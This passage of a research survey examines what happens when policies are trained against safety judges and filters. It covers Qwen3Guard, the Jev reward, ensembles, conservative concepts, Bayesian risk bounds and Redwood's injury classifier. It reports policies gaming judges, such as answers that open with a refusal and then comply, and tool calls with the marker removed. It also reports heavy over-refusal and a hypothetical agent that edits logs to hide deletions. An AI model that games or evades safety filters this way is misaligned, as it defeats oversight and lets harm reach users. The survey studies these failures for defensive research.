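A policy trained against a safety judge can refuse, an option the maths policies lacked, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) shows how readily a policy does so. Qwen3Guard's developers trained Qwen3-4B on harmful prompts, with a reward of 1 if the guard model called the output safe and 0 otherwise. Two other models judged the results on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. With visible reasoning switched off, the share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 99.7% according to one judge, and from 64.7% to 100% according to the other. Refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6%.

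The report gives a single refusal rate for harmful and harmless prompts combined, although refusing a harmful prompt is often right. If that rate covers the whole test set, the policy must have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless prompts. Its scores in mathematics, programming and science barely changed, so it had not become useless at everything.

The developers then tried a hybrid reward. A separate model scored each answer's helpfulness, but an unsafe answer could earn no more than −10 and a refusal no more than −5. The policy therefore scored best by answering safely and helpfully, and second best by refusing. Refusals fell to 5.3%, below their starting rate, and the two judges rated 86.5% and 98.1% of answers safe. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses Qwen3Guard similarly, and rewards complying with merely sensitive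 prompts twice as much as answering them safely. Both of the Qwen3Guard developers' rewards also covered the model's visible reasoning. A developer who penalises unsafe-looking reasoning can no longer treat clean reasoning as independent evidence that the policy is safe.

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) measured false accepts directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps against Jev, a commercial model that estimates the probability that an answer is harmful. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus that probability. On other prompts, the policy earned reward for not refusing. Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also judged the answers but did not affect the reward.

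The researchers counted an answer as passed harm if Qwen3Guard labelled it unsafe but Jev put the probability of harm below 7%, making it a false accept for a conservative filter with a threshold of 0.07. Passed harm fell in all 11 runs with the graded reward, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. In one Llama run it fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of the answers to harmful prompts. In the earlier formula, the effect of training was roughly that of β*D* = −1. Passed harm probably fell because Jev scored most of its misses as slightly more harmful than a plain refusal, so refusing still earned a higher reward.

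The result changed when Lee and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to every answer that Jev scored below 0.5 and 0 to the rest. Passed harm on Llama rose from 2.4% to 3.9% in one run and from 2.0% to 3.7% in the other. The formula implies the reverse, since only the graded reward can favour false accepts over safe accepted answers. But the formula assumes that training reaches the best policy for its reward. The algorithm compares eight answers to the same prompt and learns nothing if all eight get the same reward. This happened for 92% of harmful prompts under the yes-or-no reward and 70–75% under the graded one. Because the signal against harm was so weak, the reward for not refusing other prompts may have made the policy more compliant in general.

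The result was less certain when WildGuard, an openly available guard model, replaced Jev as the judge. According to gpt-oss's labels, passed harm rose in both runs, significantly in one (from 0.95% to 2.01%). Qwen3Guard's labels showed no change. Most of the answers behind the rise opened with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe, so relying on it alone would have meant missing the exploitation.

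### Safer, exploiting the judge, or refusing

A fall in total harm does not rule out exploitation. Passed harm is the total rate of harmful answers multiplied by the share of them that the judge passes. In the Llama run where passed harm fell to 0.54%, that share rose from 14% to 18%, which looks like exploitation. But total harm fell from 10.3% to 3.0%, so passed harm still fell. Training had removed the harm that Jev caught faster than the harm that it missed. In one of the yes-or-no runs, total harm also fell, from 19.5% to 12.4%, but the share that Jev passed tripled from 10% to 30%, so passed harm nearly doubled.

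The table compares four of Lee and colleagues' runs. The two harm columns average Qwen3Guard's labels for answers to harmful prompts, one over the first 50 steps and the other over the second half of training. The refusal column compares the original model with the finished one on a benchmark of prompts that a model should not refuse. The last column shows how often another model chose the finished policy's answers to ordinary instructions over the original's.

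| Run | Total harm | Passed harm | Refusals on over-refusal benchmark | Wins against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, graded reward | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 29% → 26% | 23% |
| Llama, yes-or-no reward | 19.5% → 12.4% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 29% → 24% | 34% |
| Llama, graded reward plus helpfulness | 7.7% → 3.0% | 1.25% → 0.47% | 29% → 43% | 59% |
| Qwen, graded reward | 13.0% → 3.7% | 1.14% → 0.45% | 18% → 77% | 20% |

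The first Llama policy became safer without refusing more of the benchmark prompts, although its ordinary answers got worse. The second began giving more harmful answers that the judge wrongly accepted. If a developer deployed it behind Jev with a threshold of 0.07, almost twice as much harm would get through as at the start of training. A standard test of harmful requests would have missed this, because their success rate fell from 29% to 17%. The Qwen policy's harm figures look as good as the first Llama policy's, and only the refusal column shows how much of its safety may have come from refusing to answer.

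The helpfulness term improved ordinary answers on Llama but did not reliably prevent over-refusal. The first run with this reward ended at 43% refusals and the second at 23%. For the Qwen setup in the last row, the first run ended at 77% and the second at 48%. Two runs per setup are too few to estimate how often a given reward leads to refusal.

To check the independent judges, two people labelled 200 answers from late in two of the graded Llama runs. Of the 60 that Jev had passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, only eight had a final human label of "harmful", so there was far less passed harm in those runs than the model judges' labels suggested. The annotators often disagreed, and no answer that Jev had confidently passed was labelled harmful by both. Nobody labelled answers from the yes-or-no runs by hand, so the evidence that those runs exploited Jev comes only from model judges, though passed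 harm also rose in both by gpt-oss's labels.

Model judges can also pass harmful answers. On a set of human-labelled answers, Jev confidently passed 30 harmful ones. Of those 30, the guard model Llama-Guard-3 missed 15 and WildGuard missed 16. If Llama-Guard-3's errors were independent of Jev's, it would have missed about three. A second guard model therefore catches fewer of the first one's mistakes than its own error rate implies.

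### How far the results apply to filters

Gao and colleagues' curves do not predict when a policy will start to exploit a filter. A policy trained against a reward model gets more reward for every increase in its score, whereas one trained against a filter gets nothing extra for passing by a wide margin. With a filter, the pressure comes from the task reward. The curves also track an average gold score, which can keep rising while a rare, serious harm becomes more common.

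Their more general finding does apply. A judge's accuracy on the starting policy's outputs is a poor guide to its accuracy on the outputs that training selects. Wang's experiments show this for a fixed threshold, which is how a filter works. The strongest judge accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers before training and about three times that share afterwards.

The maths policies had a strong incentive to exploit the judge, because they often could not produce the correct answer and a convincing wrong one scored nearly as well. Lee and colleagues' policies had almost no such incentive on harmful prompts, because they were not rewarded for being useful there and a refusal could score about as well as any answer. The fall in passed harm in their graded runs is good evidence that training against a safety judge need not lead to exploitation, but it is weak evidence of how a policy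 rewarded for the harm would behave. The branch-cleaning agent's incentives are closer to those of the maths policies whenever the filter blocks the only safe way to finish the job.

Agents can also work around a simple rule. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), developers penalised any response to a malicious request that contained the tool-call marker. The model still tried to call tools but left out the marker, much as Yudkowsky's argument predicts, so the developers added a trained classifier to check whether it had refused.

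Qwen3Guard's hybrid reward comes closest to training for usefulness under a filter, because a harmful answer that the guard missed would have earned its full helpfulness score. Unsafe answers fell from 52.5% to 13.5% according to one outside judge and from 35.3% to 1.9% according to the other. False accepts, the unsafe answers that the guard passes, can therefore be at most 13.5% of the trained policy's answers by the first judge's standard, or 1.9% by the second's. The safety rates don't show whether training made false accepts more or less common, because they don't include how many unsafe answers the guard passed before training.

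## Ways to make a filter conservative, and the errors that survive

A developer who expects training to find a filter's false accepts can try to remove them beforehand by making the filter more conservative. How much this helps depends on why the filter makes mistakes. For example, the branch-cleaning agent's filter might reject anything that scores 0.05 or more. It gives 0.04 to a long script that it cannot fully parse, and the script deletes a colleague's work. This is an unsure error because the score already reflected some doubt, and a slightly more cautious rule would have stopped the script. The filter also gives 0.0001 to a command that tags a branch, because it has no information about the overnight maintenance script that deletes branches with that tag. This is a confident error, and the command would pass even if the developer lowered the threshold to 0.001.

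A filter's error can have low uncertainty by one measure and high uncertainty by another. For example, a second model might flag the tagging command, or the command might be unlike anything that people have approved before. Each of the five methods below measures uncertainty differently. Each removes the errors to which it assigns high uncertainty and leaves the rest, which may include the errors that earn the policy the most reward.

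### A stricter threshold

Lowering the threshold τ removes the false accepts that score between the new threshold and the old one. In an invented example, a filter with τ at 0.05 accepts 100 unsafe actions, of which 60 score above 0.01, 30 score between 0.001 and 0.01, and 10 score below 0.001. Lowering τ to 0.01 leaves 40 false accepts, and lowering it to 0.001 leaves 10. Rejecting those 10 would require a threshold so low that hardly any safe action could pass either.

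The change needs no new model or data. But the ten errors that survive it are the hardest to find afterwards, because they score far from the threshold, and mistakes near the threshold take the least labelling to find.

A low threshold also limits total risk less than it may seem to, because an agent acts many times. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tests several filters on a gambling game in which an agent pulls one of ten arms on each of up to 25 turns, and any pull may set off an explosion that ends the game. One filter used the true probability of an explosion, so it made no estimation errors. With a threshold of 0.1 the agent still died often, although small enough thresholds brought deaths close to zero. Over 25 pulls, a 10% risk per pull would end 93% of games in an explosion, a 1% risk would end 22%, and a 0.1% risk would end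 2.5%. A developer therefore has to set the threshold according to the total risk over the whole task.

### The worst score in an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same job. Under the worst-case rule, a filter rejects an action if any member estimates the probability of harm at τ or above, so an unsafe action passes only if every member wrongly estimates that probability to be below τ.

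Researchers first tested the rule on reward models, where the worst case is the lowest score. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random seed. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a much larger model as the gold standard. In some runs they made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between human annotators. When the policy wrote up to 12,500 answers and the ensemble picked one, the worst-case rule prevented over-optimization, but averaging the five scores did not when the labels were noisy.

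Over-optimization was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The worst-case rule reduced it, but Coste and colleagues had to add a small KL penalty to stop it. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty twenty times as large, and the answers got worse.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied human preferences and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data, but they disagreed about the outputs of trained policies, especially when they came from different pretraining runs. Ensembles that mixed pretraining runs therefore worked better. In one summarisation test, a mixed ensemble picked summaries that beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from a single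 pretraining run and 85.3% for a single model. Taking the minimum of an ensemble's five scores generally did worse than combining them in other ways.

Some errors were common to the whole ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against the average score, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. In one task, summaries doubled in length. In another, where the reward was for factual consistency, the policy learned to leave out numbers. It did so under every member of the ensemble separately, so the worst-case rule would probably not have prevented it. The researchers suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from their training data. A policy can therefore move its outputs into a region where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong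 direction, and the ensemble gives wrong scores with little disagreement.

More varied judges don't necessarily solve this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy learned school maths from the average verdict of four judges from different model families. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the policy found empty reasoning templates that most of the judges endorsed. With a single judge, one such template included the phrase "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". A worst-case rule might have delayed the collapse, since some judges may have dissented, but the researchers did not try one.

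Giving the judges outside information helped more. When the policy's own model was the only judge, showing it the true answer on 1% of the training problems largely prevented the collapse, and showing it the answer on 10% kept accuracy stable.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a rate of convergence for averaged reward models and uses it to explain why ensembles mitigate reward hacking. The proof relates the loss from training on the wrong reward to the distance between that reward and the true one, measured on the starting policy's outputs. Averaging helps to the extent that it reduces this distance, but it cannot reduce an error that all the models share.

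Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make the limit precise. Suppose judge *j*'s error on an answer is *c* + *uⱼ*, where *c* is common to all *J* judges and the *uⱼ* are independent, with equal variance. Then

variance of the average score's error = Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/*J*,

expected disagreement between judges = Var(*u*)(*J* − 1)/*J*.

Adding judges reduces only the part of the error that differs between judges, and disagreement measures only that part. If all the judges give an answer 8 out of 10, its true quality may be 8, or it may be 3 with a shared error of 5. The scores are identical in both cases, so no rule that uses only the scores, including taking the minimum, can distinguish the two cases.

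In one of Afrin and Shihab's audits, a panel of four judges was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. If the judges' errors have equal variance, this implies an average correlation of about 0.56. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. In another audit, five judges scored 32 candidate answers to each of 120 maths problems. About 44 problems had a correct candidate. Selecting by the minimum score found a correct answer on 13 problems, selecting by the average found one on 12, and using the best single judge found one on nine. The difference between the minimum and the average could easily be chance, and the policy was weak, solving only 3% of problems per attempt. Certifying a limit on the error would have taken about 100,000 pairs of answers with independent quality measurements, and the researchers had 80.

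Errors shared by every filter in an ensemble set a floor on its miss rate. Suppose that every member misses the same 1% of unsafe actions for the same reason, and that each independently misses 9% of the others. One filter then misses about 10% of unsafe actions, two together miss 1.8%, and five miss 1.0%, as would a hundred. Adding filters therefore cuts the miss rate by at most a factor of ten. The shared portion may well be larger in practice, since Lee and colleagues' other guard models shared many of the commercial judge's misses.

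Where the members do disagree, the right amount of caution depends on the optimization pressure. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule by imagining an adversary who can make the rewards worse but pays a KL cost for departing from the ensemble's own spread of scores. If that cost matches the KL penalty in training, an action's effective reward is

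−(1/β) ln(average of exp(−β*r*)),

where the average runs over the members' scores *r*, and β is the optimization pressure. (Hahami and colleagues write β for its inverse.) Under light pressure this is close to the average score, and under heavy pressure it approaches the minimum.

Suppose eight of ten members score an action 1 and two score it 0. Its effective reward is 0.70 at β = 1 but only 0.06 at β = 25. At any β, training can multiply this action's odds by at most five relative to an action that all ten members score 0. With a single model that scored the action 1, the factor at β = 25 would be about 72 billion. Two low scores out of ten therefore give very strong protection, but if all ten members score the action 1, its effective reward stays at 1 for every β and the ensemble gives no protection.

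The rule also depends on how well the ensemble's spread measures its real uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimate from five members has a relative error of about 71%, not counting errors that all the members share.

### Staying near known-safe examples

A developer can also restrict the policy to actions that closely resemble ones people have already approved, regardless of the filter's estimate of harm. In Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, Yudkowsky proposes learning a rule that fits the labelled examples, is fairly simple, and accepts as few other things as possible.

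In his first example, someone has in mind a category of numbers that includes 3, 5, 13 and 19 but not 4, 14 or 28. "All odd numbers" is simple and fits, but it also admits −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" is more conservative, and "all prime numbers between 3 and 19" is more conservative still. A list of exactly 3, 5, 13 and 19 is the most conservative, but it isn't simple and would never accept a new case.

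He then considers an AI that has seen five burritos and has to make a sixth. Its rule for what counts as a burrito has to be broad enough to admit one that differs from the first five in its molecules, but narrow enough to exclude one that contains botulinum toxin. A developer who relied on negative examples would have to think of every poison, because an AI that had seen a burrito with botulinum might still not learn to avoid ricin. With a conservative rule, the developer can show the AI five burritos that happen not to be poisonous, and the rule will exclude ingredients that none of them contained.

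For the branch-cleaning agent, people might approve fifty deletions of merged local branches. A conservative filter would then accept another such deletion but reject the tagging command, because no approved action added a tag. It could do this without any information about the overnight script. Accepting only actions close to approved examples can therefore remove confident errors that would survive any usable threshold.

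A filter that approves only familiar actions can block a harmful one only if it compares the features that matter. If the approved actions included harmless tagging in a repository without an overnight script, the same command will look familiar in a repository with one, where it could cause harm. Yudkowsky notes that a poisoned burrito and a safe one can produce the same photograph, so he wants the boundary drawn around the burritos that cause the images. An agent's filter would similarly have to compare what commands do as well as how they are written, which requires a model of the environment.

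Yudkowsky warns that even a fairly simple and conservative concept might include some dangerous instances, and that a powerful enough search for the best instance inside the boundary could find them. As additional safeguards, he suggests that the system could flag unusual steps for a person to check, or treat an action as unusual if it is the only familiar-looking one with the property the search targets. The second safeguard would catch a deletion that tidies the repository far better than any other accepted action, but it would also catch a safe clean-up that did equally well.

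Conservative objective models (Trabucco et al., 2021) build similar caution into the score. Developers train the model to give unfamiliar designs low scores, so a search for high scores is less likely to select them. Used as a reward, such a model would reduce the advantage *D* of unfamiliar false accepts without blocking them. It would not reduce the advantage of false accepts that resemble the approved examples.

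Christiano (2016) doubted that developers need to build in conservative concepts at all. Suppose they have a judge, some process they can actually run, that determines whether an object is a burrito. An agent rewarded by this judge gains nothing from doubtful burritos. If it can learn the concept "definitely a burrito", it can use that concept to earn a high reward without any special machinery. (Where no such judge exists and the AI has to generalise from examples in the intended way, Christiano felt "hopeless".)

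Yudkowsky asked in reply whether this assumed a judge that knew about every poison and that the agent could not seize. Christiano thought the judge probably needed to be only modestly more powerful than the burrito maker. Developers might run the judge on 1% of burritos, so it could use fifty times the maker's resources. Christiano thought the biggest open problem in his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win.

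His argument works for the policy's own uncertainty. An agent that loses reward for every poisoned burrito has a reason to stick to recipes it is sure of. But when the judge is mistaken, the agent learns the concept "definitely something the judge accepts" instead of "definitely a burrito", and that concept includes the judge's confident errors.

### Abstaining when the filter does not understand

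A filter could output "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", and treat "don't know" as a rejection. Shlegeris's proposal relies on something like this, because a policy that does only what is obviously safe needs a classifier that signals when it can't follow what is happening. In his example, priests cast deadly spells that "were successful". A filter that output "don't know" because it couldn't tell what had succeeded would have rejected the continuation without having to recognise the injury.

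Ordinary training does little to teach a filter to signal when it doesn't understand a text. People label texts as safe or unsafe, and these labels don't record whether the model has misunderstood them. Hahami and colleagues point out that the usual loss for reward models treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label, which harms calibration. They recommend recording annotators' confidence and training with the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, because it preserves that information. This would improve the filter's estimates on cases that annotators find difficult, but annotators would still give confident labels to cases that are easy for people and that the filter misreads.

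A filter can also fail to account for an ambiguity in its training examples. In an example on Arbital, a red strawberry, a red apple and a red cherry belong to a category and a yellow carrot does not. The category could be red fruits or red objects. A model that has learned only the "red objects" rule will classify a red brick as a member with full confidence. To be uncertain about the brick, it would have to keep both rules, although they agree on every training example.

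A developer might test for understanding indirectly, as Shlegeris did by having language models continue the story about the priests. This test needs its own threshold, because a model may describe somebody being hurt in only a fifth of its continuations, and Shlegeris did not know how often it should have to do so to count as understanding the injury. The test also shows what the model can express in a story, which may differ from what the classifier uses to score one.

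According to Afrin and Shihab, a 2022 study of language reward models by Gleave and Irving found that an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual errors, and that using disagreement to choose which examples to label worked no better than choosing at random. A filter that abstains based on such estimates would reject many actions it scores accurately and accept some it scores wrongly.

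A commenter on Arbital suggested that machine-learning researchers would connect conservative concepts with KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows". A KWIK learner may answer "I don't know" a limited number of times, and its other answers must be accurate. An abstaining filter should behave the same way, but the standard guarantees assume that the true rule is among the learner's candidates. For the tagging command, that rule would have to account for the overnight script. If none of the filter's candidate rules accounts for such a script, the filter has no basis for abstaining, and training rewards the policy for finding commands where the filter fails to abstain.

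### Rejecting whatever a plausible theory calls harmful

The last method considers several interpretations at once. In the burrito discussion on Arbital, one commenter suggested taking a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and making whatever is most likely to be one. This averages over the interpretations, so an interpretation with a small probability has little influence even if it predicts disaster. Bengio and colleagues propose a stricter rule, which rejects an action if its probability of harm exceeds the threshold under any sufficiently plausible theory.

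They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote gives the wrong answer if that member is outvoted. Acting on the highest predicted probability of harm is safe, because it is at least as high as the right member's prediction. Suppose that, given the data so far, there is a 98% probability that tags are only labels and a 2% probability that a script deletes every tagged branch. The average probability of harm from tagging is then 2%, which is under a 5% threshold, so a filter that uses the average allows the command. The second theory puts the probability of harm at 100%, so a filter that uses the highest prediction rejects it.

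To decide which theories are plausible, rank them by their current probability and choose a number α between 0 and 1. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. In the tagging example, both theories count if α is 0.01. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

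P(harm | *a*, true theory) ≤ max P(harm | *a*, theory *i*),

where the maximum runs over the plausible theories. The inequality holds at every time step and for every action *a* at once.

The proof tracks 1/*p*, where *p* is the current probability of the true theory. On average, 1/*p* does not rise as data arrive, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, *p* never falls below δ times its starting value. That bound is more than α, and the combined probability of any group of theories is at most 1, so the true theory always counts as plausible and the maximum includes its prediction.

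Because the bound covers every action, it would hold even if a policy searched for the most dangerous action the filter accepts. However, it requires a very small α. In the gambling game, each arm has ten visible features, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features pay. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 1 in 20,000. An arm explodes when its payout exceeds a fixed level, so the best-paying arms are the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues chose this rule to imitate a conflict between profit and safety.

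The experiment covered 10,000 games with each filter. When α was close to zero, the filter rejected almost every pull, even at looser thresholds, because it tended to overestimate the danger. Deaths were rare, but the agents earned little. When α was close to one, the filter rarely rejected anything, and deaths were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, sometimes the reverse. The strong guarantee therefore applied only where the filter rejected almost every pull.

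A filter that overestimates the risk of most actions can still underestimate the risk of the dangerous ones. At large α, the filter often overestimated the risk of a pull, but it usually underestimated the risk of pulls with a true 50% chance of explosion. A developer who checked only how often the estimates erred on the safe side would have missed these underestimates.

The agent in these games could not learn the filter's weaknesses across episodes, so the experiment tests caution more than resistance to exploitation. Bengio and colleagues list resistance to exploitation among their open problems. A practical version would use a neural network to approximate the probabilities of the theories, and they ask how to ensure that the agent "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator". The theorem covers only exact calculation of these probabilities, so it does not protect against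 errors in the approximation.

The true theory also has to be on the list. If every theory treats tags as only labels, even the most alarming prediction about the tagging command is that it does no harm. When a small minority of theories predicts harm, an average over all of them can be confidently wrong. Bengio and colleagues' method removes that kind of error, but it cannot remove an error that all the plausible theories share. An ensemble has the same limitation.

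This method does help with one ambiguity that more data may not resolve. One theory might define harm as lost work, and another as lost work that appears in the server's log, and the two make identical predictions as long as the log is accurate. With a small enough α, both are likely to remain plausible until the log is first wrong. If the first theory counts tampering with the log as harmful, the filter can reject the first attempt to tamper with it. A filter that had settled on the second theory would accept an agent's plan to delete branches and edit the log.

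### What a tenfold cut is worth

Suppose one of these methods removes 90% of a filter's false accepts, cutting their starting share *q* tenfold. Training multiplies the odds of a false accept by exp(β*D*), where *D* is the reward advantage of false accepts, so raising β*D* by ln 10, or about 2.3, cancels the cut. For example, if *q* is 3 in 100,000 before the cut and β*D* is 10, the cut lowers the final share from 40% to 6%. Raising β*D* to 12.3 brings it back to 40%.

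In the idealised training algorithm, where β grows in proportion to the number of updates, raising β from 10 to 12.3 takes only 23% more training. The table extends the calculation to larger cuts.

| Cut in the starting share | Increase in β*D* that cancels it | Extra training needed, starting from β*D* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.3 | 23% |
| 100-fold | 4.6 | 46% |
| 1,000-fold | 6.9 | 69% |
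| 1,000,000-fold | 13.8 | 138% |

Cutting the filter's false-accept rate, *q*, tenfold helps much more against a policy that only draws samples and keeps the one with the highest reward than against a policy trained against the filter. If false accepts are rare, the chance that *n* samples include one is about *nq*, so cancelling the cut takes ten times as many samples.

These figures assume that every false accept has the same reward advantage. If the advantages differ, which errors a method removes matters far more than how many. Suppose that nine-tenths of the false accepts have the same reward as safe actions, and only the remaining tenth has the advantage that makes β*D* equal to 10. Removing the nine-tenths still leaves a final share of about 6%, almost all of it from the remaining tenth. Removing only that tenth leaves a final share of 0.0027%, even though the resulting filter looks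 nine times worse by the usual measure of false accepts.

The five methods select errors by a low margin, disagreement, unfamiliarity, a report that the filter doesn't know, or the existence of a theory under which the action is harmful. None of them takes into account how much reward an error earns. Conservatism can still give strong protection if the filter is uncertain about the errors that earn the most. But the tagging command earns as much reward as any other deletion, and the filter may show no uncertainty about it.

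The developer can also reduce *D* directly. Halving it from 0.4 to 0.2 at β = 25 divides the odds of a false accept by 148, a larger reduction than cutting *q* by a factor of 100 would achieve. Conservatism protects strongly against a policy in training when it removes either the false accepts the policy can reach or their reward advantage.

A stricter filter can also increase the advantage. Suppose the tenfold cut blocks the clean-ups that removed 60% of old branches and leaves only clean-ups that remove half, while a server deletion that the filter misses still removes them all. *D* then rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and at β = 25, β*D* rises from 10 to 12.5. The agent ends up making bad deletions 45% of the time, up from 40% under the looser filter.

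## A conservative filter on a generator that was not trained against it

Redwood Research's injury filter shows how well a conservative filter can work when the generator isn't rewarded for getting past it. The team began the project in August 2021 at Paul Christiano's suggestion. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports the final results. The filter was very reliable on ordinary stories and barely reduced output quality, but people searching for its mistakes could still find serious ones in under an hour.

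### Drawing sentences until one passes

The system read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. It failed if that sentence introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death both counted. Damage to robots and skeletons did not count, so the labellers had to ask how to classify injuries to characters such as vampires and the Terminator.

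The generator was a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on fan fiction that was mostly about the teenage spy Alex Rider. The classifier had about a ninth as many parameters. The team trained it on 166,210 labelled examples and counted an example as injurious if the labeller was unsure. The generator produced sentences until the classifier scored one below the threshold, up to a limit of 100 attempts.

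A peaceful continuation can still be useless, and Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* gives "nothing happened" and "it was all a dream" as examples. To measure this loss of quality, the team had people compare filtered and unfiltered continuations, counting a tie as half a win for each. It chose the lowest threshold at which it could be confident that the filtered text would win at least 48% of the time. For the four versions of the classifier that the team compared, the thresholds were estimated injury probabilities between 0.17% and 0.21%.

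At these thresholds the classifiers rejected about a quarter of randomly chosen continuations, but 50–60% of those that the generator proposed during filtering. The second figure is higher because a difficult prompt takes many proposals before one passes. For example, if the filter accepts 80% of continuations on nine prompts out of ten and only 10% on the tenth, it rejects 27% of continuations overall. But the tenth prompt needs ten attempts on average and the others need 1.25 each, so 53% of proposals are rejected.

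Most of what the filter rejected was harmless. In a test set of 100,033 continuations, 2,447 contained an injury. The first classifier caught all but two of these and also blocked about 24,900 harmless continuations, or ten for every injury it stopped. Even so, when people compared continuations of 5,000 prompts, they preferred the filtered ones between 49.2% and 49.6% of the time, depending on the classifier. Redwood Research had earlier summarised this as people preferring the unfiltered text about 51% of the time.

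That average includes many prompts on which the filter changed nothing. As Redwood Research pointed out when it announced the project, if the unfiltered continuation would also have passed, either one could have been the filtered text, so the filtered text should win half of those comparisons on average. The entire shortfall from 50% therefore comes from the roughly one quarter of prompts where the filter would have rejected the unfiltered continuation. For the final classifier, an overall score of 49.4% implies that the filtered text won about 48% of those comparisons, with a plausible range of 45% to 50%. The replacements were therefore nearly as good as the rejected originals, although a sample with more fight scenes might have given a worse result. On a few prompts nothing passed in 100 attempts, and the team counted these as losses for the filter.

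Ziegler and colleagues estimate an injury rate of 0.003% for the first classifier's filtered outputs, compared with 2.4% in the unfiltered test set (Redwood's first report gave 2.5%). The estimate gives extra weight to prompts on which few continuations pass, because the generator makes more proposals there and the classifier has more chances to err. It is still based on only two misses. The confidence interval runs from zero to 0.007%, and Ziegler and colleagues warn that it is probably too narrow. One miss was a character's remark implying that somebody called Alex had died. The other was a mention of a "past life", which counts as an injury only in the technical sense that a past life must have ended.

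The first classifier achieved this without training against its own failures. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the reliability to the strict threshold, and say that further work would have to test whether other open-ended writing tasks allow such a strict threshold.

### What adversarial training changed

The project's main subject was adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that a model gets wrong, add them to its training data and train again. The team did this in three rounds. Contractors first wrote failures by hand, adding 1,492 examples. GPT-3 then paraphrased those failures, adding 12,514, and finally contractors rewrote injurious texts using purpose-built software, adding 4,904. Each time, the team removed the same number of ordinary examples, so that any improvement would come from the kind of data and not the amount.

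Contractors then tried to get injuries past the first and final classifiers. The table gives the average time they needed to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | First classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the software | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without it | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

The time roughly doubled with or without the software. The estimated share of injuries in filtered outputs fell from 0.003% to 0.002%, but each classifier missed two injuries out of 2,447, so it is unclear whether the rate changed. The final classifier blocked 24.5% of harmless continuations and the first blocked 25.5%, so the final classifier's extra resistance did not come from rejecting more.

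Most texts that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones, which suggests that adversarial training fixed some failures without introducing many new ones. A researcher rated the severity of ten texts per classifier without knowing which classifier each text had fooled, and the ratings were somewhat lower for the later versions.

Oliver Habryka, commenting on Redwood Research's report, said he had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, enough that an unaided person could not find a failure. He wrote that several doublings might add up to a real guarantee, but that the first was probably much easier to achieve than the rest would be. Daniel Ziegler, the paper's lead author, agreed that there was a long way to go. He thought the team had made more progress on attacking the classifier than on defending it, and that 4,900 examples from the last round were not many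 for a model of that size. He argued that a larger model should learn more from each example, which would favour defence.

### Redwood's reassessment

Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published later in 2022, was more critical. The project had aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, and the team wrote that it had fallen "well short of that target". The team also regretted the tone of its first report, which had given a misleading impression of how much the project had achieved.

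The account includes a failure that one of the researchers found after the paper came out. The text explicitly describes a man's eyes exploding and him dying instantly, then trails off into unrelated phrases. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury, below even the strictest threshold the team had used. Finding it took about 40 minutes, and finding a similar example in the final version of the paper took about an hour.

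The contractors had rarely produced anything so blatant, which Redwood Research blamed on its own instructions. It had told them to push the score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, so they wrote borderline cases, with injuries that were implied or had happened the day before. The classifier therefore never trained on the worst failures, and the fact that contractors later found milder ones was weak evidence that the worst were gone. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting the last set of examples, so contractors who found a simple tactic could keep using it and had little reason to explore further.

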